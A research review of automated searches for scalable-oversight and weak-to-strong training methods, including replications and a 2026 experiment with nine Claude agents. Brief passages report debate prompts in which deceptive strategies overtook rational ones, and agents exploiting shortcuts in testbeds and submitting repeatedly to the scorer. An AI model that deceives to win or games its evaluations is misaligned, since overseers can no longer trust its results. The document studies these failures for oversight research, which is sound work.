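No one appears to have published an automated search over the debate or critique protocol itself. The nearest example is DebateQD, from *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the protocol fixed and searches for better debating strategies, written as prompts.

The search starts with 35 prompts in seven categories, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. The prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge cannot see. After each round, the program discards the weaker half of each category, and a language model writes new variants of the survivors. This continues for 20 generations. (One category, for inept persuasion, keeps its worst prompts as a control.)

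Reedi and colleagues compared two ways of rating the prompts. In one, a prompt gains points by winning debates, whether or not its answer is right, so the search needs no gold labels. In the other, two prompts work as a team and gain points when the judge finds the correct answer, which requires gold labels. In this experiment, the search that used gold labels overfitted more. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94 per cent smaller for prompts selected for winning, and they did at least as well on the test questions.

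Higher-rated prompts also led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. That run used only ten questions, and the correlation includes the deliberately inept prompts, which probably inflate it. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so competition can reward deception even if it helps the judge on average.

Researchers who automate alignment work have had easier targets than scalable oversight. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that train models to be less deceptive or sycophantic, among other goals. The researchers chose these problems partly because many have public benchmarks, and they contrast them with scalable oversight, which they describe as hard to supervise.

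### Searching with weak labels

An automated search can also use weaker information from people instead of gold labels. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist who doesn't know what disease a patient has may still be able to rule out heart disease. A judgement that rules out one option is called a complementary label.

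These labels can be used to estimate accuracy. Suppose each question has K options and the label rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option, while a wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If q is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. At 70 per cent accuracy, matching the precision of gold labels takes nearly four times as many complementary labels.

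Yin and colleagues used this signal to guide ADAS and AFlow, two existing programs that use language models to design workflows (sequences of model calls that together solve a task). The resulting workflows outperformed seven manually designed methods on science questions, maths problems and medical abstracts. For the medical abstracts, ADAS produced a workflow that lists the relevant medical principles, then uses them to classify the text.

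The researchers generated the complementary labels from gold answers instead of collecting them from specialists, so every label was correct and the ruled-out option was random. Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields might overlap. The search also looked for better ways to solve the tasks under a fixed method of supervision, so it did not discover a new oversight protocol.

The scores were also noisy, because the validation sets had only 88 to 120 questions. The standard error is about 8 percentage points when accuracy is estimated from one complementary label for each of 120 four-option questions and the true accuracy is 70 per cent.

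Yin and colleagues ran each search separately with two signals, the raw share q and the estimated accuracy, and reported the better result. ADAS reached 47.2 per cent on the science questions with q and 42.4 per cent with the estimate. On the medical abstracts it did better with the estimate, reaching 67.8 per cent compared with 61.6 per cent with q.

They attribute the pattern to the estimate's larger variance. But the formula only stretches and shifts q, so on the same labels both signals rank workflows in the same order. The differences of 5 to 6 points must therefore come from how the search program responds to the size of the numbers, or from chance variation between runs.

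## Do published weak-to-strong improvements hold across datasets and model pairs?

Researchers spent more than two years looking for improvements to weak-to-strong training before anyone used agents for the search. Their results suggest how far to trust a new method that has done well on a few testbeds. Other groups have confirmed the basic effect, that a strong student trained on weak labels usually outperforms its supervisor. The methods meant to enlarge that effect have been less reliable, and several help on one kind of task, or with one size of model, but make little difference elsewhere.

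### Three methods and where each helped

Burns and colleagues began with plain training, in which the student learns to reproduce the weak labels. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1. The researchers then found a different improvement for each kind of task.

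For the language tasks they changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Plain training penalises the student for disagreeing with a weak label even when the label is wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

On a yes-or-no question, f is the student's probability of yes, w is the weak label, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

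This is the same as training the student on a blended target, (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the weak label w is 0.69 and the student's own probability is 0.2, which rounds to f̂ = 0. With α at 0.5, the target is about 0.35, so the student can keep answering no. In plain training, the target would be 0.69 and the student would learn to answer yes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training. The method also assumes that yes and no are equally common, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half the predictions in each batch become yes. The researchers had balanced the language datasets, so the assumption held there, but confidence losses did badly in their tests when one answer was much more common than the other.

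Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess puzzles, especially for the larger students, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In the chess version, the supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. Small steps made sense in chess because plain training worked across small gaps between supervisor and student but failed across large ones.

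For reward modelling, generative fine-tuning on the text of the conversations raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues think it could help in every setting, but they tested it only in this one.

They also list about ten ideas that brought no consistent gain, though they did not tune these carefully. One of them, training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. The three successful methods are therefore the best of a longer list, which tends to make them look better than they are. For the confidence loss, they limited that risk by holding back GPT-4 and many of the language tasks during development.

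### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models from two other developers, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion). It used the same 22 language datasets, one of them in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25. On four of these, all three models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21.

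The team then tried to improve on this result in several ways:

- **Relabelling:** The trained student labelled its own training data again, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- **Altered losses:** The team tested the confidence loss, a version of it without the rounding, and a loss that skips items the student is already sure about. None was convincingly better than plain training.
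- **Probes:** The team trained probes on the weak labels and used them either in place of the student or to produce new labels for it. They occasionally beat the student but did badly on many datasets.
- **Filtering:** The team usually dropped the tenth of the training items on which a probe disagreed most with the weak labels. Students trained on the rest did worse than with plain training.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Model size may also explain the results. The confidence loss had little effect on models of roughly this size in the original experiments, so this pair was unlikely to show a large gain. EleutherAI acknowledges that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

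### Sixteen wins out of 21

The confidence loss came closest to succeeding, beating ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. But EleutherAI called the evidence weak, based on two statistical tests. A third test, which only counts wins, gives a much more favourable result. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this good if the confidence loss made no real difference.

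| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Number of wins | 0.013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Wins and losses, ranked by size | 0.079 |
| Paired t-test | Actual size of each win and loss | 0.135 |

The sign test treats each dataset as a coin toss, and 21 tosses give 16 or more heads about 1.3 per cent of the time. It ignores the size of each win or loss. The other two tests take size into account, so their results can differ from the sign test's only if the losses tended to be larger than the wins.

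The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, so the average rank is 11. Its p-value of 0.079 implies that the five losses had an average rank of about 15, so they tended to be larger than the gains. If their average rank had been 11, the p-value would have been about 0.02. A few large losses affect the t-test even more, because they both lower the average gain and make it less certain.

The tests therefore measure different things. The confidence loss probably helps on most datasets like these, but its average benefit could be zero. Someone choosing a method for a single new task, with no gold labels to check the result, would have reason to worry about the large drops in performance.

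Even the sign test probably overstates the evidence. It assumes the datasets are independent, but two are versions of the same one. EleutherAI also tried about ten variations on plain training. If ten useless methods were tested independently, the chance that at least one would win 16 or more times is about one in eight. That correction is somewhat too strict for the confidence loss, which was already the leading candidate before the replication began.

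### Gold labels used for tuning

Every method has settings, such as when to stop training or how much weight to give the confidence term. If researchers choose these settings by checking accuracy against gold labels, those labels become part of the method, even if the student never trains on them.

On language tasks in Burns et al., "cheating" by using gold labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 10 points compared with using weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, the gain was about 15 points for plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Allowing gold-label stopping for both methods would therefore cut the confidence loss's lead over plain training by about 10 points.

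The problem is older than weak-to-strong training. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined methods for learning from cheap, unreliable labels, such as those produced by keyword rules. Researchers had reported impressive results with these methods, but they had usually chosen the settings using a validation set of gold labels, often thousands of them.

Zhu and colleagues ran five methods on eight datasets, five times each, and varied only how they chose the settings. With a gold-labelled validation set, every method produced models more accurate than the weak labels. When the validation set had weak labels instead, the models were barely more accurate than those labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

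They then trained a model directly on the gold-labelled validation items, and it beat the elaborate methods in almost every case. On most of the classification datasets, ten gold-labelled examples per class were enough to match or beat one of the best of those methods. The hardest dataset, which involves finding names and similar items in text, needed 400 gold-labelled sentences, equal to 0.3 per cent of the weakly labelled data.

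When Zhu and colleagues also let the elaborate methods train on the gold labels, the methods lost most of their advantage over a simple baseline that trains on the weak labels and then the gold ones. The researchers recommend including that baseline whenever a method needs gold labels for any purpose.

An ordinary project that is short of labels should train on the good ones it has. Oversight projects may have no good labels, so a method that needs them for tuning may not work at all. Plain weak-to-strong training appears less fragile. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues and EleutherAI both used weak labels to decide when to stop training, and their students still outperformed the supervisors. Their models had also learned from far more text than Zhu and colleagues' model, which may have helped. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models with very little pre-training struggled to beat their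 weak labels at any point in training.

Methods described as unsupervised can still use gold labels. Some probes find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, but don't identify which end is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in choosing whichever end scores better. A probe that ranks true statements above false ones only 20 per cent of the time is then scored at 80 per cent, so no probe can score below chance. They also chose which layer of the model to read by its performance on an unmodified version of one of their datasets. Both choices, which they disclose, make the methods look better than they would in use.

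### Later tests of the same methods

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) included the confidence loss and bootstrapping among the baselines for their own method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their text experiments used product reviews and medical exam questions, with seven combinations of dataset and model pair. The confidence loss and bootstrapping each scored below plain training in six of the seven, but each beat it on three of four image datasets.

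Most of the differences in the text experiments were under half a percentage point, so they do not show that either method is harmful. They look larger as PGR when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. In one case the gap was only 1.7 points, so a 0.43-point drop in accuracy cut PGR from 0.53 to 0.27. Jeon and colleagues also had less reason to tune the baselines than their own method.

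One of their pairs had a very large gap between supervisor and student, where the confidence loss should have done best. Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised Meditron-70B, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, and the confidence loss made almost no difference. But the supervisor answered only 25.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so its labels carried little information. The large gain that Burns and colleagues found with GPT-4 still lacks a close replication.

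The basic effect was also less reliable when supervisors labelled unfamiliar data. In one test, the researchers trained AlexNet, the supervisor, on ordinary photographs and then had it label blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The student was less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Jeon and colleagues' own method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, came first in all seven text comparisons. So far the evidence for it comes from its inventors, as it did for the 2023 methods when they were new.

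Bootstrapping has held up better in chess. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of Qwen3 models on chess puzzles, each supervised by the one before. Even with plain training at every step, students in the chain scored higher than students supervised directly by the smallest model. The gain was 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 0.5 and 1.0 points for the two larger ones. Together with Jeon and colleagues' text results, this fits the original finding that bootstrapping works better for chess than for language tasks.

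### Filtering weak labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues focused mainly on filtering, which had failed in both earlier studies. They trained a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each weak label was correct. The student then trained only on the labels that the trust function scored highest.

The researchers compared several filters on five sets of general-knowledge questions, with students of eight sizes from two model families. Selecting the labels the supervisor was most confident about again made little difference, changing average accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.4 points. But it helped in seven of eight chess comparisons, where the supervisors were right at most 28.5 per cent of the time. Both results fit Burns and colleagues' experience that this filter helps only when the labels are very bad.

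The trust function did much better. On the general-knowledge questions, its students matched students trained on gold labels in five of the eight cases, beat them in one and fell short in two. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure this with "recovery", which is stricter than PGR because it starts from the student's accuracy before training instead of the supervisor's accuracy. The starting point matters, for example, for the largest student, Qwen3-14B, whose supervisor scored 52.6 per cent.

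| Training | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Plain training | 86.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Trust function | 87.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Gold labels | 87.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As measured by PGR, the student had closed most of the gap before it saw any weak labels, and the gap was almost closed after plain training. The trust function improved accuracy by 1.1 points over plain training.

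On chess puzzles the same student appeared to do better than gold labels allow, with 44.1 per cent against 39.9. The ceiling model, however, had trained on randomly chosen puzzles, while the trust function favoured easier ones. When the researchers put gold labels on the puzzles that the trust function had chosen, accuracy was 43.6 per cent. Against that fairer ceiling the student's lead was half a point instead of 4.2. (Many of the supervisor's "wrong" moves in the selected set were also stronger than the gold ones, according to the chess program Stockfish.)

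The main limitation is that a trust function needs gold labels from some dataset. For the general-knowledge questions, it learned from a different, labelled set of multiple-choice questions. It transferred well between datasets of the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for a classifier that predicts whether the strong model knows an answer. After training on one set of science questions, the classifier generalised to some degree to five other datasets, including mathematics and reading comprehension.

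Zhu and colleagues' advice also applies to Uzunoğlu and colleagues' main comparison, where no baseline trains the student directly on the labelled data that the trust function used. A simpler filter, which showed the supervisor five worked examples before measuring the supervisor's confidence, came within 0.6 points of the trust function for every Qwen3 student and beat it for one. The filter did worse with the other model family, falling 3 points behind for the largest student.

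### Choice of datasets and models

A method's average score depends heavily on which datasets and model pairs researchers use to test it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran plain training on 15 datasets with 12 model pairs, for 180 runs in total, to test whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own.

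Goel and colleagues' similarity measure builds on an older one that corrects for the overlap expected by chance. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 81 per cent of items and both wrong on 1 per cent, a total of 82 per cent. If the actual total is 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. The newer measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

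Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. A study that uses such tasks will therefore report larger gains, whatever its method. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so gains measured on small models may shrink with larger ones.

Adding datasets helps less if they all share the same convenient features. Canavan and colleagues point out three: truth is usually the most noticeable difference between the answers, true and false answers are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these features. In one, the prompt says that a character agrees with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem. In another, nearly all the computer commands in the training set are harmless, as they would be in a real search for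 malicious ones.

None of the methods tested, whether they used no labels or learned from labelled easy tasks, did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining methods helped only partly. These methods are related to but differ from weak-to-strong training, so the results do not carry over directly. But the confidence loss explicitly relies on balanced answers, and the datasets on which it succeeded were balanced by design.

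### The cost of a full replication

None of these studies compares many methods across many datasets and many model pairs at once.

| Study | Methods compared with plain training | Datasets | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | About ten | 21 | 1 |
| Jeon and colleagues, text classification | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Goel and colleagues | None | 15 | 12 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, general knowledge | 5 | 5 | 8, including two models that supervise themselves |

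New methods are often published with less evidence that their gains hold across datasets and model pairs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model by reinforcement learning, then reward a larger one for changing its behaviour in the same direction as the small one. All five combinations of small and large model improved. However, the main tests were two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The largest model-to-model gain they highlight, from 48.3 to 58.3 per cent on the 2024 problems, is equivalent to three more correct answers.

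A proper replication might cover 10 methods, including plain training, on 20 datasets with 5 model pairs and 3 random seeds, for a total of 3,000 training runs. If each run takes at most two hours on one GPU, which might be possible with models as small as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, these runs would take at most 6,000 GPU-hours. Training separate supervisors and ceilings for every dataset, pair and seed would add at most 600 runs. A hundred GPUs could do all of this in three days.

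More demanding methods would need much more compute. Feng and colleagues' example took about four hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, so 3,000 runs of that length would take 96,000 GPU-hours.

Even the full grid would detect only fairly consistent improvements. With 20 datasets, a method must beat plain training on 15 to reach a sign-test p-value of about 0.02, or on 17 after correcting for testing nine methods at once. Using five model pairs gives 100 results, but they are not independent, because a dataset that favours a method with one pair may well favour it with the others. Testing the extra pairs would show whether a gain depends on model size or family.

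Labour is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. To check other people's results, somebody has to implement ten methods faithfully, adapt them to 20 datasets and restart the runs that fail. Research agents could do much of this work, since it uses the same skills as a search for new methods. They would also have less opportunity to overfit than in such a search, because the researchers could fix the list of runs and settings in advance and withhold every score until the last run had finished.

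## The 2026 experiment in which agents searched for weak-to-strong methods

In the experiment Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, agents carried out the whole search, from thinking of a method to deciding what to try after it failed. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. Both figures come from a single model pair and a single task, picking the better of two chatbot replies.

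### Models, data and tools

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both open models from Alibaba. The student is a base model, meaning it was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable than the supervisor, the supervisor did better than guessing on the tasks, and both models were quick to train.

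They built three testbeds, each with two possible answers per item.

| Testbed | Task | Training data and first test split | Second test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Pick the better of two replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths verification | Decide whether an answer is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding verification | Decide whether a program is correct | Easy to medium TACO problems | Medium-hard to very hard TACO problems |

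HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are collections of human judgements about chatbot replies, while RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are tests for reward models. In each testbed, one part of the training data went to the supervisor and another to the student. Of the two test splits, the first resembles the training data and the second is harder or comes from a different source. The second split gives some protection against methods that fit only one dataset. The chat scores of 0.23 and 0.97 cover both splits.

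Wen and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts to a high score. They checked that a model could not solve the tasks just by recalling its pre-training data, and they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. The agents still found shortcuts in the maths and coding testbeds, so the main search used only the chat data.

The team was nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that held the data without gold labels, code for training and running models, and the researchers' implementations of earlier methods. The agents could send predictions to the remote scorer, read and post findings on a shared forum, and exchange code through a shared store. The forum and the store were outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

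The agents chose the order of their work and could analyse the data, run a small test or start a full training run at any time. They could also submit as often as they liked, so the score of 0.97 came from searching against a test set that they were in effect using for validation.

### Two people and nine agents

Before the search, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research:

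- plain training on the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own zero-shot answers
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to make the strong student write critiques that help the weak supervisor

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the third method that needs no supervisor. The strong model labels the data, and the method then corrects any labels that contradict one another. It splits the data into several parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the rest. After a number of rounds, the model trains on the final labels.

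The best of the four methods scored 0.23. The agents then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, or about 89 each. Computing and model usage cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours |
| Starting point | Published methods | The researchers' implementations |
| Assignment | Tune four methods | Try anything |
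| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents had several advantages over the two human researchers. They started where the researchers had stopped, and Anthropic's graph of their progress begins at the human baseline. If the researchers each worked eight hours a day, they worked a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. With more time and no limit on submissions, the agents could test many more variants and keep the best, so luck probably accounts for some of their lead.

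The assignments differed too. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, combine several, or train 16 students and pool their predictions. It is unclear what the researchers would have scored with the same freedom. Wen and colleagues also mention that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed with models this small. Critic training uses reinforcement learning, so the researchers probably spent part of their week on a method poorly suited to the models.

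The two efforts look more alike in cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 112 hours of work would cost $16,800 before computing, close to the agents' total bill.

That follow-up, the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, limited its human baseline in a different way. Its 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for reducing problems such as deception, with up to eight hours for each, but they could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours of searching on average, but Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

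Neither experiment gave people and agents the same time, freedom and feedback, so neither shows how good the agents are as researchers per hour of work. In the April experiment, though, a team of agents raised this score far above what two researchers had achieved by tuning known methods, and the agents' work cost roughly what a week of the researchers' time might cost.

### Correcting weak labels with Bayes' rule

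Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. These five scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so none of them is the run that reached 0.97.

One of the five, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and replaces the label with a corrected probability. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden (here, which reply is really better) and refitting a model to the estimates. The method works as follows:

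1. The strong model compares the two replies before any fine-tuning. With three wordings of the question and both orders of the replies, it produces six margins. Each margin is log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the model favours reply A.
2. The margins supply a prior, meaning the probability that a given reply is better before the weak label is taken into account.
3. The method records four features of each item: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the supervisor and the strong model agree.
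4. From these features it estimates two rates for the supervisor on that item: how often it favours reply B when B is better, and how often it favours B when A is better. It chooses the settings that make the observed weak labels most probable, so this step needs no gold labels.
5. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these rates to give a posterior, which becomes the item's new training label.
6. A student trains on the posteriors. The method then uses the student's predictions to estimate the rates again and update the posteriors. It goes through this cycle twice.

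The letter of complaint from earlier can serve as an example. The human rater preferred the first reply, but the weak label gave the second reply a 69 per cent chance of being better. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose the strong model's margins put that chance at 25 per cent. Suppose also that, on items with similar features, the supervisor favours the second reply 60 per cent of the time when it is better and 45 per cent of the time when it is worse. Then:

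P(second is better) = (0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.45) = 0.15 / 0.4875 ≈ 0.31

The training label drops from 0.69 to 0.31 and now favours the right reply. The supervisor's verdict still raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.31.

A more reliable supervisor would have had more influence. With rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the posterior would have been 0.75 and the student would have trained on the mistake. If the two rates had been equal, the weak label would have carried no information and the posterior would have stayed at 0.25.

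The method also tempers the posteriors before training, making confident ones sharper and uncertain ones softer. Training may then change the prior. If the first student gives the second reply only a 15 per cent chance, and the supervisor's rates stay the same, the next posterior is 0.19.

The method counts the strong model's margins twice, because they set the prior and also help determine the supervisor's estimated rates. When the strong model is confidently wrong, the method may overrule a supervisor that was right.

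Much of EM posterior had already been published. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) used a similar loop for images labelled by crowd workers, building on a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The 2017 algorithm works even when each image has only one label. It trains a model on the workers' labels, estimates each worker's error rates from disagreements with that model, and retrains the model on labels weighted by Bayes' rule.

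The agents' method differs from Khetan and colleagues' algorithm in two main ways. The algorithm assumes that a worker's error rates are the same for every image, while the agents' method lets them vary from item to item. The algorithm's prior is how common each answer is, while the agents' method takes a separate prior for each item from the strong model. The second change probably matters a great deal when the strong model's predictions are already fairly accurate.

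### Consistency search and evolution strategies

The method that scored 0.93 joins two published techniques, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and evolution strategies.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. If a yes-or-no question is answered both ways, exactly one of the two resulting statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. CCS trains a linear probe on the model's internal activity to satisfy this condition, without any labels. It minimises:

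loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe assigns to the two statements. The first term penalises inconsistency. The second penalises always answering 0.5, which would satisfy the first. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for zero-shot prompting and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on gold labels. It therefore recovered some of the models' knowledge but missed much of it.

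For chat comparisons, the agents' method gets its contrasting pairs by showing the two replies in both orders. It then goes through these steps:

1. It trains a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keeps the one with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no gold labels.
2. It uses the majority of the weak labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "better".
3. It weights each training item. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number.
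4. It fine-tunes the student for one pass over a sample drawn with these weights, using the weak labels and both orders of the replies.
5. It refines the student with an evolution strategy.
6. It repeats the process with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions, ignoring the highest and lowest 15 per cent for each item.

As an example of the third step, suppose the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6 and the small number is 0.1. An item on which the probe and the supervisor agree then has a weight of 0.9, and one on which they disagree has a weight of 0.06. The student will train on the first item about 15 times as often as the second.

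An evolution strategy improves a model by trial and error instead of by calculating gradients. In this case it changes only the adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original model. The method adds a random change δ to the adapter weights θ and scores the result, then does the same with the opposite change, −δ. It moves the weights towards whichever version scored higher:

θ ← θ + α · (F₊ − F₋) / 2σ · δ

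F₊ and F₋ are the two scores, α controls the size of the step and σ the size of the random changes.

Each score is an average over 200 unlabelled training items. If p is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places, an item contributes:

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student that gives one reply a 90 per cent chance in both positions has p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, for a score of 0.8. A student that favours whichever reply comes first has p = p′ = 0.9, for a score of 0.16.

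This score rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A student that always chose the longer reply, or even always chose the worse one, could get full marks. The refinement can therefore remove a bias towards the first position, but the earlier steps have to teach the student to prefer the better reply.

Ordinary gradient training could also have raised this score, but there was some published support for using an evolution strategy. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the parameters of several language models this way. On an arithmetic puzzle, one three-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5 per cent.

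Qiu and colleagues also found that evolution strategies were less likely to exploit flaws in a reward. They attribute this to the technique improving a cluster of slightly different models instead of a single one. That would be useful here because this score is easy to satisfy, although their tests did not use this score.

Even the order of the last two training steps had a precedent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) cites earlier work that trained adapters by ordinary fine-tuning and then refined them with an evolutionary method. The agents' contribution was to combine these parts, with a weighting scheme and a fitness score suited to paired replies.

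### Overlap density and the confidence curriculum

Overlap density, which scored 0.75, is a way of filtering the weak labels. It describes each training item by its embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside the strong model, and combines four signals:

- whether a simple classifier can predict the item's weak label from its embedding, after training on other items
- whether items with similar embeddings have the same weak label
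- whether the item has many close neighbours
- whether the supervisor was moderately confident, with the ideal at a probability of about 0.11 or 0.89

The method keeps the half of the items with the highest combined scores, balances the two answers, and trains the student on the remaining weak labels.

Its name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, by Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024). They argue that the most useful items contain both an easy pattern, which the weak supervisor can recognise, and a hard one, which only the strong model can learn. Overlap density is the share of such items. The supervisor labels them correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model learns the hard pattern from those labels. It can then answer items that contain only the hard pattern.

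Shin and colleagues detect these items in two steps. They first set aside the items on which the supervisor has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. Among the rest, they look for items whose embeddings are closely aligned with those of the items they set aside. The agents' method has the same name and aim as this published technique, but it doesn't make that comparison. It mainly looks for labels that fit the strong model's representation of the data.

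The first signal in the agents' filter closely resembles the probe-based filter that had failed in EleutherAI's replication. The agents' filter uses three more signals, discards half of the items instead of a tenth, and ran on a different model pair and task. Any of these differences might explain why it did better.

The confidence curriculum is the simplest of the five methods, with a score of 0.68. The student first makes two passes over the half of the items on which the supervisor was most confident. It then makes three passes over all the items, at half the learning rate, so that the less reliable labels have less power to undo what it has learned. (Wen and colleagues call this an MDL curriculum, after minimum description length, a principle that favours patterns that compress data well.)

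This result raises a question about the human baseline. The researchers had tuned four methods, including training on confident labels, and none scored above 0.23. Adding a second phase of training on the remaining data appears to have nearly tripled that score.

The second phase may matter that much, but the researchers may also have left the original method well short of its best, or the agent may have benefited from trying many settings and seeds. Giving the simpler method as many runs as the curriculum received would help separate these explanations.

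The fifth method, epiplexity, scored 0.62. Like unsupervised elicitation, it first relabels each item using models that have not trained on that item. It then measures how far the student's error on each item falls during training. For the 40 per cent of items whose error falls least, it moves the label towards 0.5, on the theory that the student cannot learn these items because they are mostly noise.

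### Different starting directions

A person gave the agents that reached 0.97 their starting directions, which were short, deliberately vague and different for each agent. One direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to reweight the training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Import AI 454* that people therefore supplied some of the diversity in the search.

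Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. It improved more slowly and finished at just under 0.69, almost triple the human baseline. On these figures, the team still achieved most of the gain over the baseline that agents with directions did, and the directions added nearly 0.3.

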